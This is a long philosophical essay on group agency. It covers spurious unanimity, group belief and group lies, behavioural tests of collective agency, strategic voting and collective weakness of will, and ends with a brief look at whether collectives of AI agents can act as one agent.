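Many economists conclude that a group needn't follow every preference its members share. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.1. They can't both be right about their chances. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because the disagreement about values offsets the disagreement about facts.

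Gilboa and colleagues would require a group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that under this requirement, the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. The group need not have a dictator, but ruling one out requires further conditions on the weights.

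Averaging probabilities brings back the problem with learning. Dietrich adds that agreement about a probability can be spurious. Suppose everyone thinks that leaving the European Union would harm Britain's economy. Some think so because they trust government advisers and believe the advisers predicted harm. Others think so because they distrust the advisers and believe the advisers denied there would be harm.

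Dietrich therefore requires the group to follow shared preferences only when the members agree on all the probabilities. If the group must also update correctly, and its opinions must not change abruptly when its members' opinions change slightly, it has to add utilities and pool probabilities geometrically. The theorem doesn't cover the case of exactly two possible states of the world. So a group can meet the usual standards of rationality for both choosing and learning, but it will sometimes reject what all its members want.

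In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman doesn't mind dying and may have a better weapon. Both gentlemen want to fight, but the group opposes the duel whether it averages their probabilities or pools them geometrically. The gentlemen then learn that the second has no better weapon. According to its earlier figures, a group that averages should now favour the duel, but it still opposes the duel when it averages the new probabilities. A group that pools geometrically now narrowly favours the duel, as its earlier figures implied it would.

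Another proposal is that the group should respect its members' shared preference when a single set of beliefs could justify that preference for all of them. The café survey fails this test, because the first partner would want the survey only if the chance of a restaurant were above 55 per cent, and the second only if that chance were below 45 per cent. Acme's first bet passes, since both blocs give the same chance of winning it. But if the board pools geometrically, it has to refuse that bet, so under this proposal the group should respect some agreements that correct updating may require it to overrule.

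All these proposals require the group to separate what its members believe from what they want, but choices alone may not reveal the difference. A partner might be eager for the survey because they expect to win, or because winning with the customers' support would especially please them. Dietrich notes that some theorists respond by rejecting the idea of spurious unanimity and following every shared preference. A group that asks its members for their probabilities and utilities separately has more information, but it relies on reports that Pettit doubted people could give.

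## Whether the voice settles what the group believes

A group ends up with a statement of what it thinks, whether it combines its members' views by voting, discussion or averaging. Pettit holds that this statement creates the attitude it describes. But companies and governments sometimes say things they don't believe. If a group can lie, something besides its announcements must determine what it believes.

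### Avowals and pledges

A person who merely reports an attitude can later claim to have misread their own mind or to have changed it. Pettit points out that because these excuses are available, listeners have little reason to rely on the report. Speakers can make their words more credible by giving up excuses. A speaker who avows an attitude gives up the excuse of having misread their own mind, and one who pledges it also gives up the excuse of having changed it.

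Townsend illustrates this with assertions and promises. An engineer who asserts that a bridge is safe avows a belief. She can later say that she changed her mind after a new inspection, but not that she was mistaken about what she believed. If she promises to repair the bridge, she pledges an intention, and she can't use either excuse for failing to repair it. Pettit thinks people can risk giving up these excuses because they have "maker's knowledge" of their attitudes. The engineer can form her belief by thinking about the bridge, so she doesn't have to search her mind to find out whether she believes it is safe.

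Pettit counts whatever a group's voice says about the group's attitudes as an avowal, because the voice creates those attitudes. If a company acts against a belief its spokesperson has stated, the spokesperson has to resign, apologise or find an excuse other than having misjudged what the company believed.

A pledge also needs something to keep the intention in place. Suppose a supplier will build a factory only if a carmaker is sure to buy its parts for ten years. The carmaker wants the factory and a reputation for keeping its word, and these rewards may be enough to keep it buying from the supplier when cheaper parts appear. Pettit adds that a group cannot pledge a desire that depends on what the desired thing is like, just as it cannot pledge a belief. If the carmaker wants the parts because they are light, it will stop wanting them when it learns that they are heavy.

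Groups can also make commitments by staying silent. If everyone expects companies to respect property and keep contracts, a company that doesn't object to that expectation counts as having pledged to meet it. Pettit follows Hobbes in saying that an agent that invites others to rely on it in this way functions as a person, whether or not it has the moral status of one.

A press officer might misread the minutes and announce a merger that the board rejected. The company could then truthfully say that the press officer made a mistake. Pettit can accept this, because the press officer was only trying to report the board's decision. The voice, in his sense, is the source that the members follow, which need not be the person who talks to journalists.

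### Beliefs that no voice has stated

Pettit concedes that a group acts on many beliefs its voice has never stated, such as its members' shared belief that an obvious inference is good. He compares this with how we credit individuals with many beliefs they have never expressed, because otherwise we couldn't make sense of what they do.

The concession covers more than logical steps. When a spokesperson states only general aims and leaves the details to routine, Pettit allows that we can infer the group's more specific attitudes from its behaviour and those aims. Suppose the directors of a delivery firm have never discussed whether the river road floods, but from November to March the firm's schedulers send every van another way. It seems fair to say that the firm believes the road floods in winter. A director who told a customer that the firm had no opinion about the road would be wrong.

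So a group's representatives can be mistaken about some of its beliefs. Pettit's claim that a group can't misread its own mind applies only to attitudes that its voice has created. It is less clear what the group believes if the board declares that the road never floods but the vans go on avoiding it.

### The argument from group lies

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group's agreed position can be quite different from what it believes. She is criticizing the joint acceptance view, whose best-known defenders are Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela. On this view, a group believes something when its members openly agree to let it stand as the group's position. In groups such as companies, only the "operative" members, those with a say in decisions, have to agree.

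*Group belief*, an essay published by Oxford University Press, gives an example that seems to support joint acceptance. A philosophy department has one graduate place left. Its members jointly accept that Jane Smith is the best applicant, although none of them believes it. They think she is the applicant the university's administrators are most likely to approve. The department then argues for Smith's merits and tries hard to recruit her. Defenders of joint acceptance say that the department believes Smith is the best applicant, because that would explain its actions.

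Lackey's counterexample is a slightly fictionalised account of the tobacco company Philip Morris. The directors all accept the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company puts this claim in its advertisements and defends it against objections.

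It seems obvious that the company is lying, and to lie, one must say something that one believes to be false. But if joint acceptance is enough for belief, the company believes that smoking is harmless and is sincerely telling the public what it thinks. Pettit's view seems to have the same consequence, because the board is the company's voice and has stated the company's position. With the tobacco company in mind, one might also suspect the philosophy department of misleading its administrators.

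Lackey makes a similar objection using an oil company that declares its clean-up chemicals safe after a spill, although its managers have no idea whether the chemicals are safe and don't care. The managers are bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lying, because they don't believe the chemicals are dangerous. Yet on the joint acceptance view, the oil company too is sincere.

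### Lackey's own account

Lackey concludes that a group's beliefs must depend on what its members believe. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sets two conditions for a group to believe p. A significant percentage of its operative members must believe p, and their combined grounds for believing it must not be substantively incoherent. The directors of the tobacco company all believe that smoking is dangerous, on the same scientific evidence, so the company believes it and lies when it says otherwise. Lackey thinks we can authorise someone to speak for us, and so to lie for us, but not to believe things for us.

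The condition about grounds rules out some cases of apparent agreement. Suppose everyone in a department thinks one candidate is the best person to hire. Half of them want the department to thrive and think the candidate is an excellent teacher and researcher. The other half want to destroy the department and think the candidate is terrible at both. Lackey denies that this department has a belief about who is best. If it learned that the candidate was an excellent researcher, we couldn't say whether this supported or undermined its belief. The members also couldn't use the belief to plan together, because their reasons would lead them to different plans.

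The reviewer replies that ordinary groups have the same problem. Some of a government's security advisers think a foreign country is stable because its economy is healthy, and others because its politics are calm. These grounds are compatible, so the advisers pass Lackey's test. But if the economy collapses while the politics stay calm, it is again unclear whether the group should change its mind. If Lackey's worry rules out this group's belief as well, groups will have very few beliefs. *Group belief for a reason* (2022) takes the opposite approach and allows a group to believe something for a reason that none of its members has. On that account, the advisers could agree on an official reason, which would determine whether the group should change its mind when the economy collapsed.

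Lackey's account also seems to bring back the discursive dilemma. In the contract case, two of the three judges support each of the majority's conflicting judgments. The two who deny liability do so on different grounds, but the grounds are not incoherent together, since both could be true. If two out of three is a significant percentage, the court holds all three conflicting beliefs. Lackey could accept that some groups have inconsistent beliefs, as some people do. Her account may be a good way for outsiders to tell whether a company has lied, but it can't replace a voice for members who need to know which belief to act on.

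### Replies to Lackey

Lackey uses the same argument against the premise-based rule, under which a group believes whatever follows from its members' votes on the premises. She says a group could keep changing its rule until it got the belief it wanted. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that a company's charter might fix the rule. If the rule is fixed and uses the members' actual beliefs, the company can't choose what it believes, even though it may believe something that no member does. This suggests that the trouble with the tobacco company is that its directors could adopt whatever position suited them, not that the company's position differed from their own beliefs.

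Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that the tobacco company believes what it says but argues that it is still at fault. If the company has the scientific evidence, it is at fault for holding a belief that doesn't fit that evidence. If the directors have agreed to treat the studies as unreliable, so that they have the evidence but the company doesn't, the company is at fault for lacking evidence it ought to have. Schwengerer compares the company to a physicist who protects a favourite theory by avoiding every talk that might refute it.

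This explains why we blame the company, but it seems to pick out the wrong fault. A smoker with lung cancer would complain that the company had deceived its customers, not that it had reasoned badly. Schwengerer agrees that the company would have lied if its board had first jointly accepted that smoking was dangerous and then told the public otherwise. But a board could then avoid lying by never jointly accepting that smoking was dangerous. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has suggested that such a notion of lying might still be useful for some explanatory purposes. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) doubts that it helps us understand what people ordinarily mean by lying.

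De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, amends the joint acceptance view instead. De Ridder requires the operative members to believe that their procedure for reaching the group's position is reliable, meaning likely to lead to the truth. They don't have to believe the position itself, so a group can still believe something its members don't. The tobacco directors knew that their procedure wasn't reliable, so the company doesn't believe that smoking is safe.

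Suppose the directors decide to adopt the opinion of a respected academic who doubts that smoking causes heart disease. De Ridder says that the company still doesn't believe what it says if the directors trust their own evidence more. But if they honestly conclude that the academic knows better, the company does believe it, even though the directors went looking for a way to hide the truth.

The amendment also helps answer the objection that, on the joint acceptance view, groups can decide what to believe, while individual people can't. A board can choose a procedure, but its members can't make themselves think it reliable. De Ridder accepts that genuine group beliefs will be rarer than defenders of joint acceptance supposed.

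However, this reply has a gap. De Ridder shows that the tobacco company doesn't believe smoking is safe, but the company is lying only if it believes smoking is dangerous. Each director believes that, but they never jointly accepted it, so on this view the company may have no belief either way, which would make it a bullshitter like the oil company.

De Ridder's condition also matters for the straw vote. A member of the tenure committee might think the candidate's service excellent but vote against it just to make the record consistent. If the members know they reached the judgment this way, they can hardly think the procedure was likely to find the truth. By de Ridder's standard, the committee then wouldn't believe its own position, even though that position would be consistent.

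### What the members act on

Pettit may already have an answer to Lackey, since on his account a voice creates a belief only because the members act on what it says. Suppose the tobacco company's denial is only for the public. Inside the company, chemists work on a less harmful cigarette, and the pension staff assume that employees who smoke will die early. The chemists and pension staff follow different instructions from those in the advertisements. Those instructions are the company's voice, so the company believes that smoking is dangerous and is lying to its customers.

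One of Marsili's examples shows that pledges can be insincere in the same way. Students ask a university faculty never again to take money from a disgraced donor. The faculty meets and decides that it would take the money if offered, although it is almost certain that the donor can no longer afford to give any. Its spokesperson then solemnly pledges that the faculty will never accept the donor's money. The faculty expects to keep this pledge, but it is misrepresenting its intention. It isn't mistaken about what it intends, so the example doesn't refute Pettit's claim. But the students can't learn what the faculty intends from its announcement unless they know that its members will follow the announcement rather than the meeting's decision.

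Lackey's own version of the tobacco case is harder, because the company also plans and acts in line with its official position. It might stop all work on safer cigarettes, set nothing aside for lawsuits and treat smokers as healthy when it calculates pensions. It would then behave much like a company that believed smoking was safe. On the robot's model, behaving this way amounts to having the belief, even if every director privately disagrees.

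But another thousand studies linking smoking to cancer wouldn't change the company's position, while a large enough payment for admitting the danger probably would. Pettit holds that beliefs have to follow data outside the group's control. The company's position follows its profits, so by this standard it looks less like a belief than an intention to act as if smoking were safe.

Pettit therefore has a reasonable answer to Lackey, but on that answer a statement by the board gives the company a belief only if the members act on the statement and the company would revise the belief in light of evidence. One has to look at what the company does to find out whether those conditions hold.

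### Reading attitudes from behaviour

On a behavioural view, a group's attitudes are whichever ones best predict its conduct. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes this approach, treating a group as an agent when we can predict its behaviour by regarding it as rational and goal-directed. The group needs no leader, joint acceptance or common voice. Examples of groups that might qualify include companies, countries, an improvising jazz band and a school of fish avoiding a predator.

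The danger is that everything will count as an agent. A stone behaves like an agent that doesn't care what happens, since such an agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Treating the stone as an agent never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, which change their way of acting in response to some changes in their situation. A sunflower turns as the sun moves, but it would presumably follow the same rule if sunlight began to harm it, whereas a company would change its advertising if it found that the advertising was driving customers away.

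Behaviour alone may not reveal a group's beliefs. If the tobacco company sets money aside for lawsuits, it may believe that smoking is dangerous, or that smoking is safe but juries are unfair. One can separate these explanations by asking what the company would do in other circumstances. If a trustworthy laboratory offered to run public tests to settle the question, a company that believed smoking was safe would have reason to welcome them, while one that knew it was dangerous would have reason to prevent them.

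### When many agents count as one

Jørgensen and colleagues make this kind of question precise by comparing two causal models of a group. The detailed model treats each member as a separate decision-maker, while the simpler one treats the whole group as a single decision-maker with its own goals. A translation between the models matches changes to the members with changes to the single decision-maker.

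Suppose someone intervenes, for example by changing what one member wants. We can work out how the members would respond in the detailed model and then translate the result into the simpler, single-agent model, or we can translate the intervention first and work out how the single agent would respond. If both methods give the same answer for every intervention that the translation covers, the simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group then counts as one agent, because the simpler model correctly predicts how it would respond to these changes.

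People who want the same thing may still fail this test. Suppose two departments of a company must each decide whether to keep an old computer system or switch to a new one. The company gains 2 if both switch, 1 if both keep the old system and nothing if only one switches. Both departments care only about the company's gain. A single agent choosing for both would switch both to the new system. But if each department does what is best given the other's choice, both may keep the old system, since switching alone would reduce the gain from 1 to 0. The departments have two stable outcomes where a single agent has one, so they aren't a single agent in this sense.

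They would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick the new system. An instruction from head office to adopt the new system would have the same effect. So although the behavioural view doesn't require a voice, a voice may be what makes a group satisfy it.

People with different aims can also pass the test, and so can parts of a machine. In an "actor-critic" learning system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Neither part aims at the reward. Yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the whole system is equivalent to a single agent that maximises reward.

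### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also use a simulation to test how well different voting methods turn voters into a single agent. They divide 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit, with diminishing returns, from the production that causes their own country's pollution, but they suffer from the world's total pollution. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary from person to person.

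The simpler model replaces the 1,000 citizens with five agents, one per country, whose utilities have the same form. The interventions make citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learns from 1,000 examples how to translate these changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries'. The researchers then test the model's predictions on 500 new interventions, against a baseline that always predicts the original levels of pollution.

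They compare three ways of voting. Under median voting, a country adopts the middle level among those its citizens vote for. Under the random dictator method, it picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

The remaining method, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), asks citizens how much they value each outcome and chooses the one with the highest total. It discourages exaggeration by charging people for the losses their answers impose on others. Suppose Ann values a new park at £100, while Ben and Cal would pay £30 and £40 to prevent it. The town builds the park, since 100 is more than 70, and Ann pays £70. If Ben had claimed a loss of £80, he would have stopped the park, but he would have had to pay £60 (Ann's loss minus Cal's gain) to avoid a loss of only £30.

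The table shows the average size of the errors in predicting pollution, added up across the five countries.

| Voting method | Baseline error | Model's error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The model fits the VCG case by construction, so the result is less impressive than it looks. VCG maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities. Adding up expressions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² gives another expression of the same form, so each country behaves exactly like one large citizen. The remaining error arises because the network learns the translation imperfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues include VCG as a simple check and say it is an unrealistic way of voting.

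Median voting is a better test because a country that votes this way isn't guaranteed to behave like a single agent with a utility of that form. The model still predicts the country's pollution well, perhaps partly because the simulated citizens of each country are fairly alike, so the median vote shifts smoothly when their preferences do.

Prediction fails under random dictators even though every dictator is perfectly rational. A country is predictable once we know who is in charge, but the next draw may bring in someone with different preferences. Pettit's spokesperson has a similar weakness if each new holder of the office ignores the last one's commitments. The test is a little harsh, though, because the model must give a single figure when the true answer depends on chance. A model that predicted the probability of each level of pollution might have done better.

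Even a successful model may not show that the countries are really agents. Some philosophers regard group agents as useful fictions, because in principle we could explain everything a group does by studying its members. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects this view and defends a strong realism about group agents. The simulation doesn't settle the dispute, since the detailed model of all 1,000 citizens already gives the right answers. The simpler model may need much less computation, and we can use it to answer questions such as how one country would react to another's new policy.

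The simulation also leaves out most of what makes it hard for a group to be rational. Each country decides on a single number, so it can't contradict itself across logically connected propositions. A real government would also have to judge whether pollution causes disease, whether a treaty limits pollution and whether the country can afford to comply. If it decided each question by majority vote, its ministers might act on beliefs that couldn't all be true. No model of one consistent agent would then predict what they all did, so on the behavioural view the government would be less of an agent.

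The interventions change only what citizens want. Nobody in the simulation is misinformed or learns anything, so we can't tell from it whether a country's beliefs would follow the evidence. Nobody can disobey either, so each country pollutes exactly as much as the vote requires, whereas a real government would have to get its factories to comply.

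## Whether members will follow the voice

A voice gives a group its attitudes only while the members cooperate. They can undermine it by misreporting the views that go into it or by refusing to do what it requires.

### Voting against what one believes

If the three judges in the contract case use the premise-based rule and vote honestly, they find the defendant liable. Judge 2, who accepts only p, thinks that verdict is wrong and can block it by voting against p. Judge 3, who accepts only q, can do the same by voting against q.

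| | p: valid contract | q: breach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote honestly | yes | yes | liable |
| Judge 2 votes against p | no | yes | not liable |
| Judge 3 votes against q | yes | no | not liable |
| Judges 2 and 3 both do this | no | no | not liable |

Judge 2 doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because under this rule a vote against p can never help the claimant. The defendant now wins, as two of the three judges wanted. But the court also denies that there was a contract, although two of the three believe there was one.

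### Which rules resist manipulation

A rule is open to manipulation if a member who disagrees with the group about some proposition could ever make the group agree with them by misreporting their own views. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a rule prevents this exactly when it is independent, meaning that the group settles each proposition separately, and monotonic, meaning that extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection.

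These conditions are enough because someone who wants the group to accept p gains nothing by lying about other propositions or by voting against p. Votes on other propositions don't affect p, and a vote against p can only make the group less likely to accept it.

Independence is necessary because if a rule violates it, there are two sets of votes that are identical on p but lead the group to different judgments on p. If members switch from the first set to the second one at a time, at some step a single member's switch must reverse the group's judgment on p, even though that member's own vote on p stays the same. Either before or after that switch, the member disagrees with the group about p and could change its judgment by misreporting their opinions on other propositions. Monotonicity is necessary because without it, a supporter of p could sometimes get p accepted by voting against it.

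Majority voting is both independent and monotonic, and so is any rule with a fixed threshold. The premise-based rule violates independence. The rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of members support it is independent but not monotonic. Under that rule, if exactly one member of a government already supports military action, a second member who favours it should vote no, because a second yes vote would make the number even and the proposal would fail.

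So the rules that resist manipulation are issue-by-issue rules, which can leave a group's judgments incomplete or inconsistent. Dietrich and List found that, on agendas where chains of inference lead from every proposition to every other, only a dictatorship resists manipulation and always gives complete and consistent judgments, assuming the group can accept or reject each proposition. The three judges' agenda is simpler, which gives them one other option. If each judge had a veto over the contract, the breach and liability, nobody could gain by lying.

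Whether members use an opportunity to manipulate the group may depend on what they care about. If the judges care only about the court's findings on the contract and the breach, the premise-based rule gives them no reason to lie, because the majority decides each of those questions separately. If they care only about the verdict, they can vote honestly under the conclusion-based rule. A group could therefore choose a rule to suit its members, but it would have to know what they cared about, and they might not all care about the same thing.

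### Moen's case for eliminating group agents

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that strategic voting removes the main reason for treating groups as agents. List and Pettit pointed out that two groups whose members hold identical opinions can reach different judgments if they use different rules, so the members' opinions alone don't explain what each group thinks. Moen replies that the choice of rule may make no difference once members vote strategically. If Judges 2 and 3 care only about the verdict, they can ensure that the defendant wins whether the rule is premise-based, conclusion-based or distance-based. Their preferences then explain the verdict without reference to a group mind.

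This works for the verdict but not for everything the court believes. The court has no view on the contract or the breach under the conclusion-based rule, but it rejects at least one of them under the premise-based rule.

Moen also claims that if the judges care about the premises instead, Judges 2 and 3 will vote for liability so that the court accepts both premises under all three rules. This is less convincing, because Judge 2 believes there was a contract but no breach, and would therefore think a court that accepts both premises is right about the contract and wrong about the breach. It isn't clear why Judge 2 would lie to bring that about.

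In another of Moen's examples, a political party will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cutting them won't harm the economy, and that cutting them won't intolerably restrict individual liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but two of them oppose the policy. Neither of these two knows exactly how the others will vote, so both vote against every premise to be safe. The party then denies that emissions cause warming, even though all its members believe they do.

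Moen relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the behavioural view, under which we expect an agent's beliefs to be mostly true. When an agent believes something false, we expect to find that something misled it or that better information was hard to get. But the evidence about warming was obvious, and every member had it. We can make sense of the party's mistake only by looking at why its members lied, so Moen concludes that we should stop treating the party as an agent.

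However, people also make mistakes of this kind. Someone who dreads the dentist may decide that a painful tooth is fine, although nothing in their surroundings has misled them. The party reasons badly, but it is still intelligible, because we could predict its behaviour quite well by supposing that it rejects any premise that would commit it to cutting emissions. Moen's argument would be stronger against a group whose members lied in different directions from one vote to the next, since its judgments might then follow no pattern. Moen also accepts that strategic voting doesn't make a group inconsistent. In the contract case, it removes the inconsistency that honest voting would have produced.

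Pettit replies briefly that the members of a group agent "remain ultimately in charge" and that he never suggested otherwise. He had already accepted in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, so their control over those attitudes doesn't count against his view. But this reply doesn't help the party with its climate policy, because members who put false reports into a voice will get bad guidance from it, whoever is in charge.

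### Getting members to vote honestly

List and Pettit suggest that a group could develop an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen objects that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and actually disapprove of lying. The last condition is likely to fail when most members like the result. Judges 2 and 3 both want the defendant to win, so neither has much reason to reproach the other for a dishonest vote that produces that outcome.

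There is some evidence that judges consider the effect of their votes. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022) compared US Supreme Court votes that decided a case with votes that did not. A justice's ideology predicted the deciding votes better than the others, especially when the vote would clearly establish a precedent. Clark and colleagues explain this with a model in which justices care both about expressing their views and about what their votes achieve. If they cared only about expressing their views, they should vote the same way whether or not their vote decided the case. But the justices vote on outcomes, so this isn't direct evidence that they misreport what they think about the premises.

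In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen is more optimistic about groups that discuss their votes openly. In one example, three regions of Belgium all want to join a common currency, but for different reasons. One expects lower transaction costs, another better control of inflation, and the third lower interest rates. Each rejects the other two reasons, but they all agree that any one of the three would be sufficient. Under the premise-based rule, every reason fails by two votes to one, so Belgium rejects a currency that all its regions want.

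If the first region also votes for the inflation argument, that argument passes and Belgium can join. Moen thinks we need not call this vote insincere. When everyone knows what the region thinks, it can accept the argument as Belgium's reason without claiming to find it convincing. The judge who secretly votes against p can't use this defence, because the other judges may take the vote as evidence that there was no contract.

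Moen argues that deliberation also encourages members to share what they know. A member who wants the group to adopt a reason has to support it with evidence that others might accept and defend it against people who disagree. This can expose weaknesses in the member's view that they had never noticed.

Moen cites research to support the claim that groups decide better when members criticise one another's views openly than when they think separately, but the support is mixed. In one of the studies cited, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe investigated why people produce fewer ideas when they take turns speaking in a group than when they work alone. Moen also discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that discussion can make groups more extreme. If most members already lean one way, they will mostly hear arguments for that side. The group's judgments might then become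 more consistent while moving further from the evidence.

Members also learn from discussion which votes would change the result. This helps those who want to manipulate the group as much as those who want to compromise.

### A committee with a weak will

Even when every member votes honestly, the group may fail to do what its members think it should. Pettit discusses this problem in *Akrasia, collective and individual*; "akrasia" is the Greek word for weakness of will. His example is an academic journal's three-member editorial committee, which decides by majority vote.

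In January the committee promises subscribers that it won't raise the price for five years. In the middle of the year it decides to send papers to external reviewers and accept their verdicts. In December it has to decide whether to treat technical papers, which cost more to produce, the same as other papers. Equal treatment would conflict with the two earlier policies. If the reviewers may accept any number of technical papers, the committee can't control its costs, and the price freeze prevents it from passing them on to subscribers.

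| | Freeze the price | Accept reviewers' verdicts | Treat technical papers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each member supports two compatible policies and rejects the third, but the majority supports all three. Suppose the committee uses the straw-vote procedure and notices the conflict. After discussion, all three members agree that the committee should give up equal treatment for technical papers, because it has already made a promise to subscribers and the reviewers are already at work. C already voted against equal treatment, so only one of A and B needs to change their vote.

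But neither of them does. A may have spent years defending technical work and be unable to vote against it, even for the journal's sake. B may hope that A will give way. When they vote again, equal treatment passes two to one, although everyone thinks the committee should have dropped it.

Pettit sees this as the group's version of deciding to stop smoking and then lighting another cigarette. The committee's own judgments require it to change its policy, and it doesn't, although nothing prevents it. This can happen without any member being weak-willed. A might think it more important to be loyal to technical authors than to help the committee, and vote accordingly without regret. Only the committee is then weak-willed, because it can't get its members to do what it has concluded is best. Pettit compares this with Plato's analogy between the order of a city and the order of a soul, and thinks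 the analogy also helps explain lack of self-control in individuals.

The committee is still an agent, because agents have to be reliably rational, not perfectly rational. We can call its behaviour weak-willed only because we expect it to act on its own judgments. Opinion polls might show that a country's population wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. As *Groups with Minds of Their Own* points out, we can't criticise the population for this in the way we could criticise a political party, because the population never undertook to keep its opinions consistent. The journal's committee did, so its subscribers can reasonably complain when it fails.

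It is less clear how often a group can fail and still be an agent. A committee that gives in to A's loyalty once has had a lapse, but if it never revised anything, its members could not rely on its decisions. The journal's members could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance that the treasurer may suspend any policy the journal can't pay for, much as a person might keep cigarettes out of the house to avoid smoking.

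### Why a member should take part

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, thinks Pettit has to explain why it is rational for each member to do what the group requires. Roth imagines three colleagues at a Chicago airport deciding whether to take the train into the city. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. As in the tenure committee, each colleague rejects a different condition, so every condition has two votes although none of them thinks they should take the train. If they follow the premise-based rule, all three take it anyway.

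One could defend group agents by arguing that the best explanations in social science need them. On that view, the irrationality of individual passengers wouldn't matter much, but Roth doubts that any social theory is well enough established to persuade people who find group minds implausible. He thinks Pettit is better understood as making the practical argument that people who share a purpose can see that they have to keep the group's judgments consistent to achieve it.

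But whoever sees this must be an individual member, because the argument can't assume that the group is an agent when that is what it is supposed to establish. That member needs a good reason to get on the train. If the member has no such reason, the argument depends on the point of view of someone who is behaving irrationally. If the member does have one, such as a personal aim of sticking to group decisions, Roth thinks we can explain the journey through the members' own intentions. The gap between what the members think and what the group does would then be a weaker reason to believe in a group mind.

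Pettit had already said in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that members must have reasons of their own. When a person's aims conflict with those of their group, he rejects the idea that the group might simply take over the person's mind, or that the two might debate the matter there as equals. Two people who can't agree may toss a coin, but he can't see how a person and a group could do that within one mind. So the person decides, and acting for the group is rational only if it serves that person's own preferences.

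This concession seems to weaken Pettit's position less than Roth suggests. A passenger's aim of sticking to group decisions explains why they board whatever the group has chosen, but not why the group chose the train. None of them wanted to take it, so we also have to know how they voted on the three conditions and what rule they used. But the concession does mean that a group can't count on members whose own preferences give them no reason to cooperate. Wages, friendship or a shared cause may give members such a reason, but they were not enough for A on the journal's committee.

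Roth also doubts that a group can intend anything if each member remains free to decide whether to act for it. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has settled the question. On Saturday they may wonder which route to take, but they don't ask whether to go unless something has happened since, such as breaking a leg. Suppose some graduate students decide to raise a complaint with the head of their department, and the task falls to Andre. If Andre still has to decide whether to do it, the students' decision doesn't seem to have settled anything.

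Some tasks can be done by only one person, so the group can't always rely on somebody else to step in if a member like Andre refuses. Even when there is a substitute, someone has to find them on the group's behalf. The students might instead rely on a prediction that somebody will speak to the head of department. Roth replies that if everyone then forgot, the students would have failed to carry out their decision, not just made a bad prediction.

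Roth proposes that Andre should act directly on the group's intention. Someone who decided yesterday to go shopping after work goes without reconsidering, and Andre could treat the students' decision the same way. This would require the group to have some authority over Andre's actions, which Roth doesn't try to establish. Roth also remains unconvinced that groups have minds.

The proposal is close to what Pettit calls acquiescence. Andre can be free to refuse without reconsidering each time, just as the cyclist intends to go on Saturday though she is free to cancel. The students' intentions would be in doubt only if members regularly treated the group's decisions as suggestions.

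### Judges who give way

US Supreme Court justices have occasionally given way so that the Court would not contradict itself. Stearns (1999), in *Should Justices Ever Switch Votes?*, studied how the Court handles the doctrinal paradox. In only three known cases, one or more justices tried to avoid the paradox by accepting the majority's view on an issue despite disagreeing with it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy did something similar in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Kennedy thought the police had not coerced the defendant's confession, but five other justices thought they had. He accepted their conclusion for the purposes of the case and voted to overturn the conviction, explaining that the state court needed clear instructions because the defendant faced the death penalty. Roth asks for this kind of reason, since an individual judge can care whether another court will know what to do.

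Stearns points out that when a justice gives way, the Court's decision fits its views on the issues, but that justice's vote conflicts with their own reasoning, so the inconsistency moves from the group to one of its members. More often, no justice switches when the paradox arises. In *Miller v. Albright* (1998), a citizenship case, every justice held to their own view, and the Court's decision went against the result implied by its majorities on the separate issues.

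## Whether a collective of AI systems can act as one agent

In an AI collective, several AI systems, or several running copies of one, work on a shared task. Most of these systems are AI agents, which combine a large language model (a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text) with tools for tasks such as running code or sending messages. A judge may refuse to change a vote for the sake of the court, but AI systems might be more likely to change theirs for the sake of the group, because developers train them to follow instructions.

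List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that group agents and AI systems have a lot in common. He defines an agent much as Pettit does, so both a robot and a company can qualify. He even suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware. He thinks group agents and AI systems must each meet standards of rationality as wholes, but leaves the details for others to investigate.

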